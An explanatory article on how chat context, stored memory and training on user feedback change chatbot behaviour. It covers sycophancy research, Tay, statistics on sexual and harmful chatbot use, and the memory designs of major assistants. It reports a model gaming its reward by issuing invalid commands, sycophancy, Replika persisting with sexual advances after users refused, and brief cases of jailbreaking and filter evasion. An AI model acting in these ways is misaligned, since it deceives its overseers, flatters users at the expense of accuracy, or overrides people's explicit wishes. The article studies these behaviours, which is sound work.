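# How user interactions feed back into chatbot behaviour: memory, communication patterns and harmful use

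## How a chatbot can be changed by the people who use it

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. A model's abilities and behaviour depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Chatting with the model does not change them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the developer usually trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, and any feedback from users goes into a later version.

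A frozen model keeps no record of what anyone typed. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, calls each request to a model "independent and stateless". For the model to use an earlier message, the program has to send that message again. A chat feels continuous because the program resends the growing transcript at every turn.

The context window is the text a model can read when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. Besides the conversation, the window usually holds a system prompt, which contains instructions and notes that the provider places before the user's message and the user seldom sees. Many products also put stored notes about the user there.

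Users can change a chatbot's behaviour in three ways. They can add to the conversation, leave notes that the product inserts into later conversations, or supply material that the developer uses to change the model's weights.

| Route | What changes | How fast | Who notices | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The transcript in the context window | By the next reply | The person in that chat | Start a new chat |
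| Stored memory | Notes that the product adds to later context windows | Usually by the next chat | That user, in many chats | Delete or correct the note |
| Later training | The weights | Weeks or months as a rule, hours in at least one product | Everyone who gets the new version | Restore an older version or train again |

### A request for harsher insults

Suppose a user is writing a comic speech and asks a chatbot for insults about a friend. The first batch is mild, so the user types "harsher", and then "harsher" again. When the model writes the third batch, its context window contains both requests for harsher material and the two earlier batches. A model that continues text in keeping with what came before will tend to make the insults harsher still. Its own replies add to this effect because each one becomes part of the input for the next turn.

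Nothing outside that chat has changed. Someone else who opens the same chatbot at that moment gets the mild version, and so does the first user in a new chat if the product has no memory. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from user interactions, similarly notes that a model corrected by a user may improve its answer while the feedback is in the context, but that the improvement disappears once the feedback is gone.

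Suppose the product saves the note "Prefers brutal, insulting humour." Products differ in how they write and select such notes, but in the simplest design the program joins them to the user's new message. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models use memory, writes this prompt as p = [M ‖ q], where M is the stored set of statements about the user, q is the new message, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The model's weights don't change. If the user asks for comments on a job application a week later, the note is still in the context window, and the comments may be insulting. *PersistBench* calls this cross-domain leakage. It is one form of overgeneralization, which means applying a remembered preference or permission outside the situations it was meant for. Deleting the note prevents this, provided that no copy remains in a summary or in old chats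 that the product also searches.

In the third route, the user presses thumbs-up on the cruellest lines and the developer trains on such ratings. One person's clicks hardly count among millions, but if many people reward the same thing, the next version may write harsher insults for users who never asked for them and have no note to delete. It is also unclear what the model should learn from the word "harsher". It could mean that this user wants a rougher speech, that comic speeches in general should be rougher, or that the chatbot should be ruder to everybody. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this as the central difficulty, because one message may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no good reason for any lasting change.

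Training is normally slow. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to one ChatGPT model in about a year. The cycle can be much shorter, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one for Composer, Cursor's coding assistant. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current model, converts them into scores, adjusts the weights, runs tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Even with this cycle, the model does not learn during a chat.

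Developers cannot undo a change to a chatbot's weights just by deleting data. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025, it first altered the system prompt as a stopgap and then restored the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Such a rollback also removes the good parts of the update. Removing one learned behaviour without affecting others is harder still. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares it to brain surgery and says that no reliable method exists.

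The routes can also affect one another. For example, a saved note can make the insults harsher, the user then rates those insults, and the ratings are used in the next round of training.

### Reward models and sycophancy

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. They start with prediction on an enormous body of text (pre-training), go on to examples of instructions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train on preferences. In the classic form of this last stage, people see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

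1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points to 88%. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

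The reward model lets a developer score far more answers than people could read, but it also reproduces the raters' tastes and adds errors of its own. Companies combine its scores with other signals. OpenAI says it tries to reward correctness, safety and answers that users like, among other things. A user feedback signal is any measure of users' reactions that can be used as one of these signals, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep talking.

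Such measures only approximate what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing what the developer intended. Jackson and colleagues describe a case in Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so these commands never received a bad score, and the model learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. A subtler problem is that most preference data record what people like in the moment, which may differ from what serves them in the long run, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?*.

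Sycophancy is the failure people most often blame on ratings. It means agreeing with, flattering or siding with a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Writing harsher insults on request is therefore not sycophantic in itself, but assuring the user that a grieving colleague will enjoy the insults probably is.

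Two papers from late 2026 weaken the usual explanation for sycophancy, which is that raters enjoy agreement and so training on their ratings makes chatbots sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three datasets of human choices and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset by Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of the gap appeared where the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, it grew to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and fell slightly below zero in Community Alignment. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what instructions they are given.

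In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These are small models, and a consumer product that trains on its own users' clicks could behave differently. The evidence on pre-training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a finding of sycophancy in models fresh from pre-training, and a failure to reproduce it on OpenAI's models. A chatbot's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that its users caused it. Showing that they did requires knowing how the model behaved before it was trained on their feedback.

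### Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, predates all of these systems. The company released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24, and took it offline about sixteen hours later, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) puts Tay's output at more than 93,000 tweets.

The simplest abuse worked through the current conversation and didn't require the chatbot to learn anything. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and it did, and that many of the most glaring examples follow this pattern. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a post on a personal blog, relays an outside analyst's argument that the feature was a scripted rule left over from an older chatbot library. Microsoft has not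 confirmed this.

Tay may also have carried abuse from one user to another, but this is uncertain. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, which would be a kind of memory. Neff and Nagy write that Tay and its Chinese predecessor, XiaoIce, could store and search "conversational scenarios" and rank possible replies. If those scenarios included what Twitter users had just typed, Tay could have repeated one troll's words to strangers without any change to the model's weights. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed the invective as part of its learning process, and quoted a Microsoft researcher's promise that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it, but neither statement establishes that Microsoft retrained the model during those sixteen hours.

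Microsoft disclosed little about why Tay posted abuse. Its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), attributed the abuse to "a coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerability. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) complained that the company had identified the training material only as "public data". Tay is good evidence that strangers can make a public bot post abuse within a day, but its value as evidence that a chatbot picks up its users' views has been greatly overstated.

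### Forbidden, offensive and harmful

Tay's tweets were offensive, they embarrassed Microsoft, and some of them harassed real people. These are separate complaints, but discussions of chatbot misuse often treat them as one.

Harmful use injures the user or others, or gives serious help to someone who would injure them. A provider may also forbid content for reasons of law, reputation, payment or the age of its users, so breaking its rules is not by itself harmful use. An adult who coaxes a private erotic story out of a service that bans erotica has broken a rule and perhaps hurt nobody. Whether content offends depends on the audience. Insults written for a comic speech about a friend may offend half the guests and still be welcome to the friend. The same insults, sent every night to a former partner, are harassment, whether or not the provider's rules cover them.

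Conversations can also be harmful when the language is polite. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages across dozens of exchanges and received scripts that included timing instructions and manipulation tactics. Some users who sent such messages later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, in which a chat could seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers treat deference to a chatbot as a problem only when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions at odds with their own values.

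### Entrenchment

Entrenchment occurs when a pattern of use becomes more frequent, more extreme or harder to leave because the system adapts to it. A user may want harsher insults each month because their tastes are changing, not because the chatbot has adapted. A researcher who claims entrenchment therefore has to show that the pattern grew, and that it grew less where the chatbot did not adapt.

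To test the effect of memory, a researcher could randomly assign users to have memory on or off and follow them for some weeks. The researcher would measure the share of chats that contain the request, the severity of the content on a fixed scale, and how often users who say they want to stop return to it. Suppose requests for insults rise from 10 to 16 per hundred chats with memory on, and from 10 to 13 with memory off. Memory then accounts for three of the six extra requests. If requests rise equally in both groups, memory has not made them more frequent. To test the effect of training, the researcher would compare users who receive the older version of the model with users who receive the newer one. To test the effect of a single conversation, the researcher would compare a long chat with a fresh one that ends in the same request.

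Data from ordinary use rarely show what caused a change. In feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, and that users gave them a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if user ratings were entrenching harmful behaviour. However, the researchers list two other possible explanations: different people may have begun to submit feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

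## Why some users seek sexual or harmful content

Estimates of how much chatbot use is sexual range from less than one conversation in a thousand to about one day of use in seven. Services attract different users and permit different content, and researchers count in different ways, so no single figure holds for chatbots in general.

### How common sexual requests are

In 2024, the Washington Post analysed WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. According to VICE, 7% of the conversations were attempts to get sexual content, compared with about 20% for creative writing and 18% for homework. beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that the final analysis covered nearly 40,000 conversations and used only each user's first prompt of the day. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post of the same title, says the journalists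 categorised a random sample of 458 queries. If the 7% comes from that sample, it is based on about 32 queries, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 10%.

WildChat's users were also unusual. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WildChat as a gateway that offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their logs. Free, anonymous access suits people who would rather not make sexual requests from a personal account. Agreeing to share logs should discourage such requests, because people tend to behave better when they know that researchers will read their messages, but the appeal of free, anonymous access seems to have been stronger. OpenAI's moderation classifier, a model that labels text by type of harm, flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users had also agreed to logging,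 and 2.9% in ShareChat, which Yan and colleagues built from chats that people had published as links. These rates cover every kind of offensive content, and the ShareChat rate is biased because people publish the chats they are happy to show.

Providers report much lower figures. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, only 0.4% of messages involved games or role-play of any kind, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) puts romantic or sexual role-play at less than 0.1% of conversations, from a starting set of about 4.5 million. Both methods can miss sexual writing. OpenAI may classify an erotic story as writing, while Anthropic removed story-writing at the outset and kept only role-plays with at least four user messages. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so its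 figure partly reflects what the product permits.

The most recent public data come from *sharetrawl*, a collection of published chats from nine services, last updated in September 2026. A language model labelled 1,921 of the 243,997 conversations (0.8%) "sexual". Because the model was screening for harm, it may not have labelled ordinary erotica. The maintainers also remove child-safety material before publishing.

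The highest figure comes from a study of children's use of chatbot apps. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) recorded what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 apps between January and September 2025. They counted in user-app-days, each covering everything one person typed into one app on one day. Sexual role-play appeared on 15% of these days, and 16% of users engaged in it at least once. It was more common among younger users, appearing on 11 to 19% of days for those under 12 and at most 8% for those aged 16 and 17. However, some of the recorded ages are probably wrong, and an older relative may have been using a shared tablet.

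That 15% probably overstates how much of children's chatbot use is sexual, because the researchers left out chatbots inside apps such as Snapchat and included many apps made for role-play. They suspect the rate is higher among children in general, since these children's parents had paid for a monitoring app. But parents may buy such an app because they are already worried.

| Data | Unit counted | What counted | Share |
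|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2024 analysis | A user's first prompt of the day | Attempts to get sexual content | 7% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Message | Games or role-play of any kind | 0.4% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversation | Romantic or sexual role-play with at least four user messages | Under 0.1% |
| sharetrawl, 2026 | Published conversation | "Sexual" label from a model screening for harm | 0.8% |
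| US children's chatbot apps, 2025 | One user's day in one app | Any sexual role-play typed by the user | 15% |

How common role-play appears to be depends a good deal on what is counted. A single role-play conversation may contain a hundred messages, so role-play can make up a far larger share of messages than of conversations. A count based on first prompts misses role-play in any conversation that began with something else, such as a homework question.

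### What the records show about motives

Chat logs show what people typed but rarely why. A torture scene may come from a novelist, a bored teenager, a safety tester or someone with a victim in mind. Forum posts contain reasons, but only from people willing to explain themselves to strangers. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examined Reddit forums about companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship, romance or role-play rather than tasks. Sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships, while companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. Some of these forums ban explicit material and some users may prefer to keep it private, so the low figure is poor evidence of what people do in their own chats. App reviews are also selective, since they come from people pleased or annoyed enough to write one.

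Records of this kind can establish that a motive exists. They can't establish how many users share it, and one person may have several.

### Fantasy and interactive fiction

Fantasy is the motive with the best evidence, most of it from Character.AI, where users write characters for other people to chat with. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI bots and analysed 2,468 of them. These were the 1,468 most popular in English, by messages exchanged or upvotes, and a random sample of 1,000 others. The researchers also coded 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums.

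| Feature of the bot's description | Popular bots | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Jealous or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Character from existing fiction | 39% | 57% |

The broad "intimate" category includes boyfriends and wives, but also secret crushes and characters merely described as flirty, so the 63% does not measure sexual content. The descriptions show what a bot's creator had in mind, but the researchers did not see any chats.

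The popular bots had more intimacy, unequal power and violence than the random ones, as we would expect if many users look for these things. But the site may also have steered people towards bots that were already popular. The typical plot would be familiar to readers of romance novels. For example, the user is the assistant of a celebrity chief executive, or owes money to the mafia and falls into the hands of its boss. Most characters with a stated gender were men, and the user usually had the weaker position. In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman said the bots look more like fan fiction than a replacement for companionship. Reddit users gave similar accounts. Some used the bots to get past writer's block, and one enjoyed not knowing what the character would say next. Someone who asks for a cruel mafia boss in such a story does not necessarily want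 cruelty outside it.

Users complained about both too much and too little sexual content. Some disliked bots that turned romantic too early, including one user who received a marriage proposal after a single compliment. Others were disturbed by flirting in a family role-play, or by coercive scenes they had not asked for. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Character.AI had tightened its filters, which sometimes cut off a reply halfway through, and one user reported that even kissing and cuddling were no longer allowed. The study gives no counts of these complaints because the researchers coded the Reddit posts for variety, not frequency.

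### Privacy, loneliness and distress

A chatbot lets people try out a sexual interest without revealing it to a partner or acquaintance. One Reddit user in the Character.AI study spent free time showing bots how to practise BDSM (bondage, domination and sadomasochism) in a healthy way. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that stigma may lead others to explore such interests with a bot, but they did not test this and leave it to future research.

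Privacy also matters to people who only want information. Maheux and colleagues put questions about sexual health in the same category as requests for explicit material, and 16% of their young users had typed something in that category at least once. The published totals therefore do not separate a child who asks what a condom is from one who asks for a naked picture.

Users often describe loneliness in their own accounts. In the Character.AI forums, one person valued feeling loved and cared for by a partner, which they had never experienced in real life. Another coped well around friends and family but could not be with them all the time. Anthropic found that people who turned to Claude for companionship often described persistent loneliness, existential dread or trouble forming connections. It left sexual role-plays out of the rest of its analysis because there were so few, so this finding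 does not link loneliness to sexual requests. Any relief may not last. One Character.AI user who averaged almost seven hours a day came away feeling lonelier. A later section covers such compulsive use.

Distress overlaps with loneliness but leads to different requests. A Reddit user described using role-play to rehearse situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, without the risk of anyone getting hurt. The user considered this part of recovery, although a transcript might alarm an outsider. Others treated the service as an escape from an unbearable life, or as a milder substitute for addictions that had harmed them.

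Some people in distress ask for things that could injure them. Anthropic found that when Claude resisted requests in coaching conversations, the users most often wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. In counselling conversations, they had most often expressed an intention to harm themselves. These users may not be trying to break rules. In *sharetrawl*, the model labelled 783 published conversations (about 0.3%) as involving self-harm, but people in a crisis have little reason to publish their chats.

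### Curiosity about limits

Many people test a chatbot's restrictions to find out what happens, and they can enjoy doing so without a harmful aim. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of playful exchanges that early ChatGPT users posted on Reddit, describes one user who told the chatbot to pretend it had no restrictions and then asked for its biggest pet peeve. ChatGPT answered, "people who don't follow the rules." Other users demanded that it choose which of two people to save, or tried to make it state a preference between two messaging apps.

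Part of the reward for evading filters is social. In the Character.AI forums, users compared ways to get round the filters, asked one another for advice and posted their successes, which others praised. But it is hard to infer a user's motive from evasion alone, since some wanted to defeat the filter while others only wanted to finish a love scene it had interrupted.

Publicly shared conversations give a rough idea of how often people try to talk a model out of its restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking. The model used to label conversations in *sharetrawl* marked 1,173 of them, or 0.5%, as jailbreaks. Sharing could bias this number either way. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* point out that people publish what is funny or outrageous, whereas Yan and colleagues suspect that users keep their jailbreaks out of public links.

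### Anger and abuse

The main evidence on abusive messages comes from FlowGPT, a site where users publish their own chatbots. For *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) searched the site in May 2024 for the tag "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). They used four accounts because the site personalized its results, and kept 376 English-language bots with at least 1,000 conversations each. Three-quarters of these bots played characters, and most of the others wrote stories. The researchers also collected 307 sessions that users had made public, involving 160 of the bots.

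Two automatic classifiers, a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a Google product, searched the sessions for sexual, violent and insulting text. In users' messages, GPT-4o-mini found sexual content in 47% of sessions and violence in 21%, while Google's tool found them in 39% and 14%. Both found insults in about 12%. Their results differed more for the bots' replies, where GPT-4o-mini found violence in 19% of sessions and Google's tool in 5%. GPT-4o-mini's labels for violence and insults in those replies also matched human readers' judgements poorly, so the figures for users' messages are more reliable.

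The researchers read 90 of the sessions themselves, a small sample. Users were insulting in 17 and bots in 11, and users made violent threats in 9 and bots in 6. Bots were sexually aggressive in more sessions than users were, 49 compared with 34.

Li and colleagues suggest that the bots may serve as an outlet for aggressive thoughts. In one session, a user described grabbing a character by the legs and swinging her into a window. Sessions with insults also often involved sexual violence or other abuse, particularly when the bot played a slave or a victim. Such text could reflect real anger or just a taste for violent or abusive fiction, and the researchers did not interview anyone.

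The keystroke study gives some reason to doubt that anger explains most of the violence. Maheux and colleagues found violent text on 6,460 user-app-days, but users sought support for anger or frustration on only 627. Even if all 627 included violence, they would make up less than a tenth of the violent days. Violence often appeared on the same days as sexual or romantic role-play, which suggests that much of it belonged to stories. The comparison is imperfect because if a child took out their anger on a fictional character without mentioning it, that day would not be counted among the 627.

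It is also unclear whether venting at a chatbot calms people down. Li and colleagues cite research in which expressing violent thoughts calmed people, while Maheux and colleagues cite video game studies in which taking part in violence predicted more aggressive thoughts than watching it did. Neither body of research was about chatbots.

### Intent to harm others

Of the possible motives, a wish to harm other people has the least evidence. About one in twenty of the FlowGPT bots promised to answer anything, and what they offered included malicious code and instructions for making drugs. Among the sessions with these bots that GPT-4o-mini flagged as violent, Li and colleagues describe two about bombs, one about physically hurting people and one about an internet attack. One bot's advice for making a bomb began with obtaining "a massive amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium". That is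 no serious help, and the user could as easily have asked out of curiosity as out of malice.

It is also hard to tell from larger collections why users seek harmful content. In *sharetrawl*, the model gave 483 conversations a label for cyberattacks and 326 a label for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, together about 0.3% of the total. A student, a security professional and an attacker might all have conversations that receive one of these labels.

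Intent is easier to judge when the request has an identifiable target. Maheux and colleagues cite press reports of a surge in requests to "undress" celebrities or classmates in pictures, and early research linking such images to bullying and extortion. A person who makes and shares a fake nude of a classmate harms her even if he meant it as a joke.

### Chatbots that turn conversations sexual

Chatbots also introduce sexual content themselves. Li and colleagues asked each of the 279 FlowGPT characters for examples of what they could do together. About 38% proposed everyday activities or adventures, 33% flirted and 25% suggested something openly sexual. In the public sessions, GPT-4o-mini classified 23% of cases as containing sexual text from the bot alone, and Google's tool classified 17% that way. These users had picked a bot with an NSFW tag, so they may well have welcomed sexual content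 they did not explicitly request.

Many users of Replika, a companion chatbot with more than 10 million registered users by October 2024, clearly did not seek sexual content. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started from 154,315 Google Play Store reviews written between 2017 and 2023 and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers rejected 240 of these as mistakes, leaving 800. The true number may be higher, because the readers did not check the thousands of reviews that the model had passed over.

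In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described a chatbot that persisted after they had objected. Another 106 concerned unwanted photos that the chatbot sent or requested. In 85 reviews, the app's own controls had failed. Users had told the chatbot to stop, voted down its replies or chosen a non-romantic relationship, but it carried on. One user had selected "brother" to avoid this and still received advances. At least 21 reviewers identified themselves as minors.

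In 93 reviews, users complained that the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange and the app then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue. Some received a blurred picture with an offer to reveal it, in one case by the seventh message. If a company counts each resulting purchase as a sign of demand, it will overestimate how many users came looking for sexual content.

The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews, but this figure does not measure how common harassment is, because most users never write a review and the researchers could not check the conversations. The complaints do show that a log full of sexual messages is weak evidence that the user wanted them, particularly if the log omits what the chatbot wrote. The keystroke study has this weakness and acknowledges that some of the violence it recorded may have been a reaction to the chatbot.

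Some reviewers blamed other users for corrupting Replika. This is possible, because Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that by August 2021 the app ran on a version of the language model GPT-2 that the company had fine-tuned on user feedback. But the complaints also followed the company's own decisions. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began to send selfies, and reached their highest share of reviews that December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Heavy press coverage came later, so it does not explain the peak. Italy's data protection authority then barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, the company restricted erotic role-play, and the complaints fell sharply.

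## How assistants record and recall user preferences

Some Replika users told the app to stop flirting, but it continued. An assistant can respect such a request in a later chat only if the product saves it and adds it back to the context window.

In the simplest design, p = [M ‖ q], all the stored notes M go into the prompt with the new message q. Large products now store more than they can usefully insert, so they add a selection step. If S(M, q) stands for the part of the store that the software picks for this message, the prompt becomes

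p = [S(M, q) ‖ q].

A preference can change the answer only if something wrote it into M and the selection step then picked it out.

### How a note comes about

Users can ask an assistant to save a note. Meta suggests starting with a word like "remember" or "save", as in "Remember that I'm vegan." The assistant can also save a note without being asked when a message seems to contain something useful for later. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card.

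In ChatGPT's older memory system, the model writes notes about the user during the conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in data files that users had obtained from OpenAI. The model sends the text of each note to an internal tool named "bio", which returns the message "model set context updated". ChatGPT therefore stores the model's paraphrase of what the user said. For example, when one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the note read "User likes Nirvana."

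Newer systems can also write notes outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines many past chats into an up-to-date picture of the user. It needs no cue such as "remember" and can revise its earlier notes. Anthropic instead moved note-taking into the conversation during 2026. Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it now saves topics during a chat, so they are immediately available in the next one.

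Condensing many chats into a few lines loses detail. Microsoft's *Memora*, a memory design for AI agents, tries to avoid this by keeping detailed records with a separate, lighter index for finding them. Condensing can also produce a wrong conclusion from correct observations. In an example from Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos from a golf course that a user loves golf, when the user only goes to the course because of their son.

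Providers prevent their assistants from saving some kinds of information. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says Claude never stores criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates the company's usage policy. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* rules out saving information that appears to break Google's terms, and Meta AI does not save details that Meta considers inappropriate or unsafe.

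### How notes reach the next prompt

The simplest selection rule is to insert everything. Claude's older system does this, adding its whole summary to every new chat outside a project. This is practical for a page of notes but not for years of email. Gemini 3 can read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", which finds the relevant pieces and condenses them until they fit.

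To find them, Gemini calls search tools, and part of the search relies on dense retrieval. In dense retrieval, a program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare a message q with a stored item m is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

sim(q, m) = e(q) · e(m) / (|e(q)| |e(m)|).

A score near 1 means that the question and the stored note are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means that they are barely related. A question about dinner can therefore bring up a note about vegetarianism even if they share no words. Venkatachary does not give Gemini's own scoring rule, which may be more complex.

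An assistant can apply a stored preference too broadly or fail to apply it when it is relevant. Venkatachary describes the first problem as "tunnel vision", in which someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops. In the second, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

### From a remark to a changed itinerary

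OpenAI illustrates its system with a trip to Singapore. To make the steps visible, suppose that in March the user is planning a different holiday and types, "I can't sleep without strong air conditioning." In other chats they ask how to photograph birds, complain about crowded bars and get help with a Python program. They never ask ChatGPT to remember any of this. The background process reads the chats and adds four items to M:

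- m₁: needs strong air conditioning
- m₂: enjoys wildlife photography
- m₃: prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar
- m₄: is learning Python

In May, the user asks for help with a work trip to Singapore in July, with a few free days at the end. The software selects the first three items and leaves out the one about Python, so the model reads [m₁, m₂, m₃ ‖ q].

In OpenAI's demonstration, the answer about a Singapore trip without memory suggested Marina Bay, Chinatown and a choice between nature and the beach, with meals at hawker centres, Singapore's large food halls. The answer with memory planned a full day around a bird park and a night safari. It made air conditioning the deciding factor in choosing a hotel, and recommended hawker centres only at quiet times because the user disliked cramped seating. After the trip, the background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to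 "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Without this update, a user who is back in California and asks for takeaway may get a list of places open in Singapore at five in the morning.

OpenAI picked these examples to show the feature at its best. Its own test results, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, are more modest. The 2026 version scored 82.8% on recalling facts, 75.1% on staying current and 71.3% on following preferences. These are large improvements. The preference score was 55.3% a year earlier, and The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a starting point of 31.4%. But ChatGPT still fell short on more than a quarter of the preference test.

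### Five designs

| Design | What the product keeps | What the model reads later | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Short, separate notes | All the notes, or those that seem relevant | ChatGPT's older system, Meta AI, Claude's topics |
| Memory summary | A running description of the user | The description, or parts of it | ChatGPT's current system, Claude's older one |
| Search over past chats | The transcripts | Passages that match a search | Claude, Gemini |
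| Project memory | A separate store for each project | Material from that project | Claude, ChatGPT |
| Agent notes | Files the model writes while it works | Files the model opens | Claude's memory tool for developers |

Saved memories are the easiest to inspect, because each one is a sentence or a short file that the user can read. But they go out of date, because they are revised only when the user or the model returns to the subject. A summary can keep up with changes and include things the user only implied, but its lines are harder to trace to a particular chat.

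Search preserves the original wording, including details that a summary would leave out. However, it finds only passages that match the search terms or embeddings, and it may return an old passage without the later message in which the user changed their mind.

Project memory limits which chats can use a saved note. Simon Willison wanted this for a woodworking project in which ChatGPT would play a pangolin, so that the role would not carry over into his other chats. OpenAI released such an option in August 2025.

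Agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools, need notes about the work as well as the user. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude checks a folder of files before it starts a task and can create, change or delete those files as it works. The developer's own program stores the folder, so the developer decides where the notes are kept and for how long.

### The main products in late 2026

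Products combine these designs, and they change often enough that a description from a year ago may be wrong.

ChatGPT now relies mainly on a continually updated summary, though some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, instructions the user has written, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for personal context when this seems likely to improve a reply, and does not search the whole history each time. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary users see may omit material ChatGPT can use.

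Claude keeps a list of short topic files. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, shares this list with ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, and the search appears as a step in the conversation. Anthropic does not specify whether Claude reads every topic file at the start of a chat or only some.

Gemini draws on three sources: instructions the user has saved, past chats, and data from other Google products. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini determines which of them could help with a given message. Memory of past chats is on by default where it is available. It began to reach British users on 29 April 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that it had reached Gemini's voice mode. Gemini connects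 to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube only with the user's consent, and Google has excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from the rollout of these connections.

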